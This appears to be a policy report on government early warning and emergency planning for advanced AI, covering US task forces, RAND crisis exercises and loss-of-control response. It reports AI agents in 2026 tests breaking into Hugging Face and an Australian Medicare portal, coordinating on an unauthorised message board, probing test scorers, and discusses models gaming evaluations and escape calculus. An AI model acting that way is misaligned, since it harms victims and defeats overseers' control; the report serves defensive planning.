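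Thresholds would be more useful if each one came with a duty. For example, if a model completed a week-long hacking campaign unaided in a test, the NSA might have to alert electricity companies within a day. If AI doubled the speed of a laboratory's research, the National Security Council might have to meet. The level of each threshold affects how much warning officials get. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, one generation of AI speeds up research two or three times and the next speeds it up tenfold, after which the developer loses control. A threshold at a doubling would have alerted officials one generation before the emergency, while waiting for a tenfold increase would have left them almost no time.

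Analysts must interpret a result before anyone can act on it, but the people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that make them. Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 addresses this by creating an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of outside experts, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). These experts could help a duty officer tell a software fault from a model's attempt to escape, if they already have security clearances when the officer calls.

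It is also unclear whom a company should call in an emergency. A laboratory that discovers a model has copied itself to a server in another country might reasonably contact the NSA, the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA or the White House. Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, and a dedicated unit that would alert the president's national security advisers. No law sets a deadline for telling Congress or allied governments about such an event.

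### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October 2026. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the members, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice among the outside participants.

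The Force can recommend but not regulate. Under its charter, it is to review the risks of AI and the existing channels for reporting hacks and other incidents, and suggest how agencies could respond better under powers they already have. Officials told the Journal that risk would still be managed mainly through industry. An intelligence chief is well placed to combine reports from American companies with secret information about foreign ones. But Clayton also describes the Force's purpose as keeping the United States ahead, and says "the risk of not being first is high". The Force might therefore be unreceptive to a warning that pointed towards slowing down, even though it is meant to receive such warnings.

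The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, and commissioned a report from the president's science and technology advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Adopting the charter started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027, though the Force could continue beyond it or pass its work to an agency. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. According to the same article, the Force's first case concerns an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

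That week the Force's leaders also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Michael is building a reporting system meant to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules). In November the Force turned to incentives. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that agencies had been urged to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, to encourage the companies to report serious ones (reported in Arabic in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*). On 3 December the Force met companies that had signed the White House accord and agreed dates for several of its commitments, including external auditors by the end of the year (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the full list).

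Limiting liability makes sense if the aim is early warning, because a company that expects a lawsuit will let its lawyers examine an incident before it tells anyone. But the Justice Department has set up its own task force to organise criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, which is also the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Unless Clayton and the attorney general agree on what prosecutors may do with an incident report, a cautious company will still hesitate to send one.

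### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress gave the Pentagon a more explicit duty to think about AGI. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the secretary of defence to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet quarterly and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Its members are senior defence officials, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. They must forecast how AI will develop, assess adversaries' progress, analyse the threats, and write policies for reducing the risks of advanced systems such as AGI.

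Under a related Senate bill, summarised in Congress Docket's *S. 2604*, the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have led the committee, with the deputy heads of the armed services among its members. The text on Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation, would have required a public, unclassified report and closed the committee at the end of 2027. Congress enacted a different text, so these provisions show what the bill's sponsors intended but may not match the committee's present rules.

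The committee has no authority over AI companies, and the public record contains its mandate but none of its findings. Its usefulness will depend on how often it revises its forecasts. Its report is due ten months after the deadline for creating it. At the doubling rate that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate, AI would be able to complete tasks roughly five times as long by the end of that period. A forecast from the committee's first meeting could therefore be badly out of date by the time Congress read it.

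### Which proposals governments have adopted

Wasil and colleagues set out most of the elements of a warning system in 2024. They wanted officials to interview laboratory staff regularly and to place auditors inside companies, as nuclear regulators place resident inspectors at power stations. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025) proposes a programme to improve what it calls situational awareness, policy agility and incident response. It accepts the Trump administration's preference for light regulation and argues that preparation protects innovation, because a disaster might turn the public against AI as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power.

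CNAS's most important proposal is that the White House's science office prepare a plan now for compulsory reporting and testing, in case the voluntary system fails. CNAS expects voluntary sharing to become less reliable as companies have more to lose from transparency. Writing the plan would take few resources and would not commit anyone to using it. The plan would need to define what counts as failure, though, or officials could treat every late report as an exception.

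| Proposal | Source | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI to lead federal work on AI risk | CNAS | Not adopted. The NSA director sets the threshold for hacking ability, and the Super Intelligence Force coordinates. |
| A permanent working group on AI and national security | CNAS | Partly adopted. The Force does similar work but has a 120-day term. |
| A plan for compulsory reporting and testing | CNAS | No plan is public. |
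| Regular reports to Congress on AI risks | CNAS | Partly adopted. The Pentagon's committee owes Congress one report. |
| A staffed channel for reporting emergencies | Wasil and colleagues | In progress. Michael is building an incident-reporting system. |
| Government auditors inside laboratories | Wasil and colleagues | Not adopted. Companies that signed the accord will hire their own auditors. |

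The US government has mostly adopted the proposals that help agencies talk to each other. It has been slower to give officials independent access to AI labs, which would do more for early warning because agencies can't share information they don't have.

### How warning fails

A model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test's scorer worked. That is different from hiding an ability, but a model that studies how people will judge it could learn to show them only what they hope to see, which would reassure a government about a system it should worry about.

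Tests also become too easy. The research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025. The best model at the time solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version and Epoch declared the test saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. A slightly better model and a vastly better one would now get almost the same score. Governments need a harder test ready before models master the current one, which is difficult if experts take a year to write it.

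Outsiders can't verify many of the companies' claims, such as Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that its models lead. Government secrecy adds to the difficulty. In August the White House was working with companies on safety measures that it kept secret, while lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). Congress can't judge a warning system it isn't allowed to see, though there are good reasons to keep the details of a defence secret.

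Visibility into Chinese laboratories is worse. Michael told a Senate subcommittee in May that the United States had a lead of six to 12 months and that a recent NIST evaluation had found it growing (The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*). The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* gives other estimates of three to six months and about seven months for openly available Chinese models. It also quotes Carlos Perez, a security specialist, who points out that China has unreleased models, so the real gap could be smaller or larger. A planner who assumed a 12-month lead when the true lead was three months would expect nine months more warning than they had. Chinese analysts face a similar problem with the internal models of American companies, and little public evidence shows how they deal with it.

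### A worked example of false alarms

Even a good test will produce mostly false alarms if the danger it tests for is rare. Suppose a government assesses 1,000 models, 10 of which are dangerous. Its test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. On average, the test will flag 9 dangerous models and 99 harmless ones, so an alarm has about an 8 per cent chance (9 in 108) of being correct.

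That may still be enough to act on. The earlier example of a measure that costs 1 and saves 20 needs a probability above only 5 per cent, so a single alarm would justify it. If the measure cost 5, the probability would have to exceed 25 per cent, and the government should then give the flagged models a second test. If that test has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it will flag about 8 dangerous models and 10 harmless ones. That raises the probability to 45 per cent, which justifies the more expensive measure. However, using both tests misses about two of the ten dangerous models instead of one.

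A second test helps much less if the same trick defeats both. Counting alarms wouldn't reveal the problem. If dangerous models learned to recognise the original test and its catch rate fell from 90 to 45 per cent, the number of alarms would drop only from 108 to about 104, which officials would probably put down to chance. They can measure the catch rate directly by asking one team to train a model with a hidden dangerous ability and another team to find it. They can't do this with a model inside a Chinese laboratory, so they will know much less about how far to trust an alarm from abroad, and a mistaken response to one could start a conflict.

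## What crisis exercises have shown

When a serious alarm about AI comes, a few senior officials will have to advise a president or prime minister within hours, probably on a kind of crisis none of them has handled before. Governments and think tanks rehearse for such moments with tabletop exercises, in which players talk through their response to a fictional crisis. The exercises on advanced AI so far show fairly clearly which questions divide experienced people, but they are much weaker evidence about which responses would work.

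### RAND's "Day After AGI" method

RAND's exercises on AGI use a format called "The Day After", which RAND had earlier applied to nuclear proliferation and then, in *Strategic Information Warfare*, to attacks on information systems. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the AGI version, which takes two hours and requires no preparation from players. Usually 10 to 16 people play members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that agrees on advice for the president. A facilitator chairs the meeting as national security adviser.

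The scenario is set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world that otherwise resembles the present. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about an unfolding crisis. The players question the expert, debate their aims and discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have drafted. The second turn is set later, when the crisis has usually got worse. The players advise the president again, and the facilitator asks what they now think of their first response. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it.

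Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts compare the notes from several runs. They look for the judgements the advice depended on, the capabilities players lacked, and the "playbooks" (written plans for a type of event) players wanted. The analysts include needs that players only implied, so the published findings rest partly on the analysts' interpretation of the discussion.

The short format lets RAND repeat a scenario with different people. By October 2025 it had run 52 exercises across nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. He counts more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per exercise. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations. RAND has published findings from only some of the scenarios. Girven lists one called Cyber Surprise among the subjects of later reports.

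### Two Moonshots and the value of being first

Six groups played a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims its model has already crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks the US government for direct support.

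*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the players first had to decide whether to believe what they were told. The 12-month timetable assumed a good deal about what Chinese engineers could do, and the American company stood to gain if officials accepted its claim. The players wanted the government to be able to check both the timetable and the claim. They also debated what was holding American companies back. Many favoured more investment and looser energy regulation, and some saw a case for giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

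The players' advice then split over what the first country to build AGI would gain. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response that would bypass normal government procedures to save time. They were also more willing to consider steps that would speed up American development but destabilize relations with China. Players who worried more about AGI's safety than about falling behind were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Players also gave different estimates of how much time was left because they meant different things by "AGI".

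Participants who had read the same intelligence reports gave opposite advice, and much of the difference came from beliefs about AGI that the reports could not confirm or refute. In a real crisis, a president's advice might therefore depend on which advisers were present. A government could reduce that risk by commissioning an assessment beforehand. The assessment would need to estimate what a country with AGI could do in its first month and first year that a rival could not copy or block, and specify what evidence would change the estimate. The committee might still disagree, but its disagreement would at least be about particular capabilities.

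### Robot Insurgency and the question of who attacked

The Robot Insurgency scenario opens with a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States, and similar attacks hit other countries. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through computer networks worldwide and begun to take over factories, for reasons nobody understands.

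RAND ran this scenario four times from spring 2025, and in every run the players' advice depended on who or what was behind the attack. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter or forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was an uncontrolled AI, the United States and China would have to cooperate even more closely, because they would need to lock down networks together before the AI agents spread further. The players concluded that the United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

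Participants also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and uncertainty about this pushed them towards more aggressive measures. This is dangerous because officials who expect another attack may retaliate with less certainty about who was responsible. Suppose a forceful response to China would prevent a loss of 30 if China was responsible and cause a loss of 50 if it was not. The response is worthwhile only if the probability that China was responsible exceeds 62.5 per cent (50 divided by 80). If officials expect a second attack, so that the same response would prevent a loss of 70, the required probability falls to about 42 per cent, and the government could act even if China was probably innocent. Retaliating by mistake against a nuclear-armed state could cause a loss far greater than 50, which would raise the threshold again.

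Players proposed investing in faster attribution and preparing steps that make sense whoever the attacker is. These steps included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker may have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses, but the term has a narrower meaning here than in peacetime planning, because the steps can still do harm. If officials isolated the wrong data centre, for example, a hospital could lose its computing.

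Attribution is harder when AI agents carry out the attack. Investigators have to find out which model the agents use, who launched them, and whether that person intended the result. If the agents run on a Chinese company's openly available model, that is little evidence of the Chinese government's involvement, since anyone can download the model. Even if investigators prove that a particular company launched the agents, the attack could still have been an accident. Such accidents are no longer purely theoretical, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without any hostile government behind them.

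The US government would depend on network owners for much of the evidence, because they hold the records of what the agents did. The players suggested that the government could interpret those records by either building its own expertise or arranging a rapid partnership with the laboratories.

### Viral Uplift and the European exercises

The largest published set of RAND exercises concerns biology. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic. Several states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons.

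Players disagreed about whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The answer to the first question should influence the answer to the second. If AI mainly helps trained biologists work faster, intelligence services can watch a fairly small number of people. If it lets many untrained people make a weapon, they cannot watch everyone, and restricting the models becomes more important.

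The players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. This recommendation is among the easiest in the series to accept, because a system that detects an unusual virus early would also help in a natural pandemic. Better surveillance would not replace international rules. NTI (2025), a report by an American security organisation that ran an exercise on AI and biology at that year's Munich Security Conference, argues that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks the capabilities and agility to manage the problem.

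European officials have played a different scenario in the same format. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND's European branch developed them with UK AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet whose government had publicly backed and funded a model called FlowGPT, which criminals then used for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards and openly available weights, so the cabinet could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

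The government's stake in FlowGPT made the decision harder. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a company that ministers had treated as a national asset. Ministers also had no independent way to assess the model, so they had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. An American administration that invested in a laboratory or relied on its software could find itself in the same position.

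Some of the players' difficulties had simpler causes. They spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem for the cybersecurity agencies, because nobody had set a threshold beforehand. They could not decide which systems to protect first, because those agencies had no baseline assessment of which were most exposed. A ministry could fix both problems in peacetime without waiting for better AI science.

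### The Canadian workshop

In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a day-long workshop in Ottawa. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. They considered what AI might look like in 2030 and what each possibility would mean for national security, but they did not act out a crisis.

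*AI National Security Scenarios* describes five futures, which differ in how capable AI becomes, how well people can control it and how many developers are at the frontier:

- In "AI Stall", progress stops near today's level. Governments promote adoption and strengthen their cyber defences.
- In "Precarious Precipice", AI is very capable but short of AGI. Users can mostly control it, but society becomes vulnerable as it hands over more decisions.
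- In "Hypercompetition", two or more actors have superintelligent systems they can control, and the main danger is war.
- In "Hyperpower", only one actor has such a system and could use it to impose a global tyranny.
- In "Rogue ASI", nobody can control the superintelligence.

Comparing several futures corrects a weakness in the crisis exercises. A group that spends two hours on a rogue AI will naturally ask for tools against rogue AI, whether or not the same money would do more good elsewhere. Officials who compare futures can look for policies that work in more than one. International cooperation, for instance, is needed in each of the last three futures, though for different purposes. But the workshop's policies are broad. One is to prevent anyone from developing AGI until the risk is judged tolerable through a legitimate process. Officials would still need to work out what to do on the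 first day of a crisis.

The report also considers what a country without a leading AI company can do. If the United States and China will not cooperate, it recommends that other governments lay the groundwork for agreements that the two could join later. The American exercises barely address such countries' options, because their players always advise the US president.

### What players wished they already had

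Players in very different scenarios wanted governments to have their own technical experts. The Two Moonshots groups needed them to check a company's claim to have built AGI, the Robot Insurgency groups to identify the attacker, and the European cabinets to assess FlowGPT. RAND helped to design all three exercises, so their results are not fully independent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on a separate series of 43 games over four years. It finds that the interests of companies and governments are difficult to align, that races to develop AI are destabilising, and that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

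The Robot Insurgency players also wanted communications that would survive the attack, backups for finance, food and health care, and a way to deter other states from exploiting the emergency. All four groups wanted a back channel to China, set up in advance, for discussing an uncontrolled AI. The players wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down everything, but they didn't know which machines those were or whether the government could shut down only those. For a list of infrastructure to protect, they fell back on the broad sectors defined by the Department of Homeland Security, such as water and energy.

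Players were less certain about what to tell the public. Two of the Robot Insurgency groups discussed asking civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, but some players objected that people would wreck equipment the country needed. The European officials preferred to send specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk. That seems the better starting point, because a general alarm mostly frightens people, whereas a water company can act on a warning about a particular controller.

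### A sample contingency plan

The finding about attribution can be the basis for a plan. The illustration below covers the first 24 hours of a major cyberattack on the United States by an unknown attacker. Its numbers are policy choices.

| Part of the plan | Sample provision |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Cyberattacks kill people or cut off essential services in at least two states, and after two hours analysts have less than 80 per cent confidence in any explanation of who is responsible. |
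| Decision-maker | The national security adviser convenes the Principals Committee within two hours of the trigger. Agency heads can take the protective steps below before it meets. Only the president can order retaliation. |
| Legal authority | The homeland security secretary uses existing powers to direct civilian federal agencies. The energy secretary uses emergency powers over the electricity grid. AI companies provide analysts under contracts signed beforehand. |
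| First-day actions | Agencies isolate affected federal systems, switch to backup communications, ask companies to disconnect listed equipment and preserve copies of the attacking software. Two separate teams assess who is responsible and report after six, 12 and 24 hours. |
| Message to foreign governments | "Cyberattacks have cut off essential services in several US states. We have not determined who is responsible. Please tell us at once if you see similar attacks. Our military precautions are defensive." |

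The European players lost hours arguing about whether the event was a crisis, so the trigger uses facts that officials can confirm quickly. The 80 per cent threshold leaves a margin above the 62.5 per cent in the earlier example. Two teams are better than one because a single team may settle on the attacker it already expected.

Getting the news to decision-makers within two hours requires a reliable route. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests adapting CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. Under rules from 1979, any official could write a CRITIC message, but only the NSA could forward it to recipients. An AI version would need a similar gatekeeper, or recipients would soon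 start ignoring it because of false alarms.

Legal authority is the weakest part of the plan. The homeland security secretary's emergency directives bind civilian federal agencies but not private companies, which own much of the equipment at risk. The energy secretary can give orders to grid operators for up to 15 days at a time, but only after the president declares a grid security emergency in writing. A cyberattack qualifies only if it involves a "malicious act", and government lawyers should decide now whether an AI system acting on its own can commit one. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence, though how far he could use it against AI companies is contested. Signing contracts with those companies in advance would avoid a legal dispute during an attack.

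China should receive the message as well as allies, because it may be a victim too. But if China is the attacker, a list of which American defences failed would help it attack again. Washington could therefore share with China only the technical signs that any victim would already have seen, and give the rest only to close allies. Its actions also need to match the message. If Washington says it is taking defensive precautions, it could put air defences on alert, but sending an aircraft carrier to the Taiwan Strait would contradict that claim.

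After 24 hours, the president would choose among separate plans for a hostile state, a terrorist group and an uncontrolled AI. If the evidence was still unclear, the protective steps would continue and the committee would review them daily.

### Crises that still need plans

In her paper, Hastings-Woodhouse considers how to make any future US government AGI project safer, without arguing for one. She wants planners to prepare for five crises in about as much detail as the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the US plan for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. She gives each crisis a few sentences at most, so most of the planning remains to be done.

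| Crisis | What Hastings-Woodhouse proposes | A question the plan must answer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States pauses because its AI has become too dangerous | Tell China, ideally show it verifiable evidence, and seek a non-proliferation treaty | How can Washington prove the danger without revealing how to build the system? |
| A nuclear-armed state threatens to attack the US project | Prepare for threats up to and including nuclear strikes | What would Washington offer, and what would it refuse? |
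| China has built AGI or is about to | Prepare for compelling evidence of this | What evidence is compelling enough to act on? |
| A foreign state steals the model weights | Plan an emergency response and crisis diplomacy with the thief | Whom should Washington tell, and when? |
| People inside the project try to seize power | Prepare for an emergency shutdown or military intervention | Who gives the order if senior leaders are involved? |

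Among the published exercises, Two Moonshots is closest to the third crisis, but it starts when China decides to pursue AGI and Washington still has up to a year to respond. None of the RAND scenarios with published findings starts with an American pause, stolen weights or an attempted coup.

An exercise about a pause in AI development would be worth running soon. If the United States announced a pause, Chinese officials might suspect a trick to make them stop too. If some players took the Chinese side, the exercise could test which evidence would convince a sceptical rival that the pause was real.

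An internal power grab needs a different kind of exercise, because the people who would normally run the response might be the suspects. The Canadian workshop recommends checks that would stop any one faction from controlling powerful AI, whether in a company, a country or the world. To apply this principle, a plan would have to name specific people, such as the officer who can cut power to a data centre and the officials whose orders that officer should refuse. A plan known only to the project's leaders would be useless against them.

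### What these exercises cannot establish

Only 17 of the 50 people who took part in the four Robot Insurgency exercises were current or former government officials. Eleven of them were in the last group, while the third group had one official and 11 analysts. RAND invited officials whose agencies dealt with AI or might be affected by AGI, people who had shown an interest in the subject, and others its experts recommended. Officials who think AGI is a distraction were probably less likely to attend, so the exercises can't show how common any view is in government.

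The scenarios also shape the results. Robot Insurgency was designed to focus on loss of control, and its first turn asked players how to respond when they didn't know who had attacked, so it is unsurprising that every group discussed attribution. The more informative finding is that the players' preferred responses to China and to a rogue AI were incompatible, because this came from their own reasoning.

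Agreement among a few groups can be a coincidence. If only half of all such groups would raise a particular issue, there is still a one in 16 chance that all four would. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so the groups did not all play the same game.

Everyone in Robot Insurgency played on the American side, so the exercise couldn't show whether China would accept an offer to cooperate. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an exercise with a simulated Chinese opponent. Members of two congressional committees played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The agent gives players an opponent to outwit in a familiar kind of contest, but it would be a less reliable guide to how Chinese leaders would react to a rogue AI, for which there is no doctrine or record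 of past operations.

None of the results is a forecast. Girven describes the aim of RAND's series as "not prediction but preparedness". Robot Insurgency was set in late 2025 and early 2026, and that period passed without an attack of the kind it describes. The exercise's value doesn't depend on whether such an attack happened.

The exercises have also not yet tested whether the capabilities that players ask for would help them. RAND plans to give some future groups rapid attribution or a ready-made playbook. If RAND randomly assigned groups to play with or without the sample plan above, it could compare how long they took to agree and how often they blamed the wrong attacker. A government would learn more about the value of such a plan from even a few dozen runs than from another list of what players wanted.

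## Emergency plans for AI outside human control

If investigators trace an attack to an AI system that nobody controls, a president has no government to negotiate with, sanction or threaten. A small group of researchers has produced most of the detailed public work on what to do instead, much of it in the past two years. Incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 added some evidence of how quickly companies and officials respond when AI agents break into other people's computers.

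### Why threats may not work

In the Los Alamos paper *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that the United States has no clear way to deter a rogue AI, meaning a powerful system outside human control. Deterrence works only if an opponent notices a threat, weighs the consequences and changes its behaviour, and an AI might not weigh consequences as people do. Sanctions, lawsuits and even bombing might be ineffective against an AI that could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computers and electricity.

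Destroying one copy out of thousands may not matter to an AI system that cares only whether some copy survives. A government that tried to bargain might not know what the system wanted, and an agreement with one copy might not bind the others.

But Generous and colleagues go too far when they conclude that retaliation could never coerce such a system. They describe it as self-preserving, so it has something to lose. It also has something like a territory, because it would need physical infrastructure to operate worldwide. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five kinds: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies. A government that can't coerce the system with threats may still be able to make it less likely to succeed, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Gruetzemacher expects strong defences to do this by making a takeover harder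 to plan.

Suppose a system would gain 100 units of value by escaping human control and lose 25 if it tried and failed. Trying is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 20 per cent, so defences that cut the chance to 10 per cent would deter it. But a system that expects its developer to replace it next week might lose only 1 unit by failing, so even a 2 per cent chance of success would make trying worthwhile. Gruetzemacher likewise warns that systems expecting a replacement may take significant risks. Planners should therefore choose defences that work even if they don't deter a system from trying to escape.

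Generous and colleagues recommend three preparations, all of which they think need legislation. The first is disciplined monitoring, including an isolated computer for studying rogue AI in realistic conditions. The second is dedicated response teams with resources already in place. The third is secrecy. Developers train AI on public text that includes plans for detecting and stopping it, and Generous and colleagues compare this to giving an enemy one's war plans. But power companies can't rehearse a plan they haven't seen, so a government could publish who may order a shutdown and keep its detection methods secret.

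### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

During a July test of their hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the attack was an unintended by-product of the models trying to solve the test. The agents used an unauthorised message board to share technical information and coordinate without human direction, according to Avcioglu (2026) in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

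Avcioglu adds that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that Hugging Face recovered traces of roughly 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July. That is an average of nearly three actions a minute over the campaign's roughly 108 hours.

Hugging Face's own security team detected and contained the break-in. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by 26 May OpenAI's models had already reached the internet from a test environment, and an internal team had noticed. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

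The second case began before the Hugging Face attack, but the victim learned of it much later. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament.

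| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian dates) |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July, with related actions from 9 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI detects or records it | 19 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time from break-in to notice | 9 days from 11 July | 83 days |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face's security team | OpenAI, while reviewing old test and training runs |

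OpenAI sent its warning to an email address where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia has a 24-hour cyber operations centre, but staff found the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email, or about three months after the break-in.

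Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to know more before contacting anyone. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. The company now notifies victims before it has all the facts, and it told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That is a large improvement, but the agents at Hugging Face did much of their work within 13 hours.

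Both cases show where responders lose time even when the developer is willing to help. OpenAI could still stop its own tests, though, so neither case shows how a response would go against an AI that resists shutdown.

### Detection

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, follows an emergency from detection through escalation to containment. The developer has almost all the authority over detection, since it decides what to monitor and holds the records. Somani and colleagues found that independent evaluators check little of this work. They also found no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Anyone can modify an openly available model and run it where no developer is monitoring it.

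Searching for past incidents is also expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips to review some 50 petabytes of data. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. A government agency would struggle to repeat that search even if it had the data, so it needs the right to question the company's results and examine samples itself.

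Officials also need a shared definition of loss of control. Gruetzemacher counts an incident only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which would exclude both the Hugging Face and Medicare cases. Somani and colleagues use a broader definition, which covers cases where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI and the consequences may be catastrophic. The narrow definition suits a plan for national emergencies, but a reporting rule based on it would have left Australia uninformed.

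### Escalation

Inside a company, managers decide when to escalate a problem to someone with more authority, and the Super Intelligence Force can't order them to. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and industry safety frameworks differed on how to escalate risks.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a graded scale. Level 3 means several incidents in ordinary use that follow a consistent pattern. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, evidence of strategic concealment or measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few ways to contain the system remain, so a government would have to act well before then. The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on this scale because it did measurable harm but started in a test. Governments could avoid disputes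 over levels by using a simpler trigger, such as requiring a developer to tell both the victim and a government duty officer within 24 hours of learning that its AI had run code on someone else's computers without permission.

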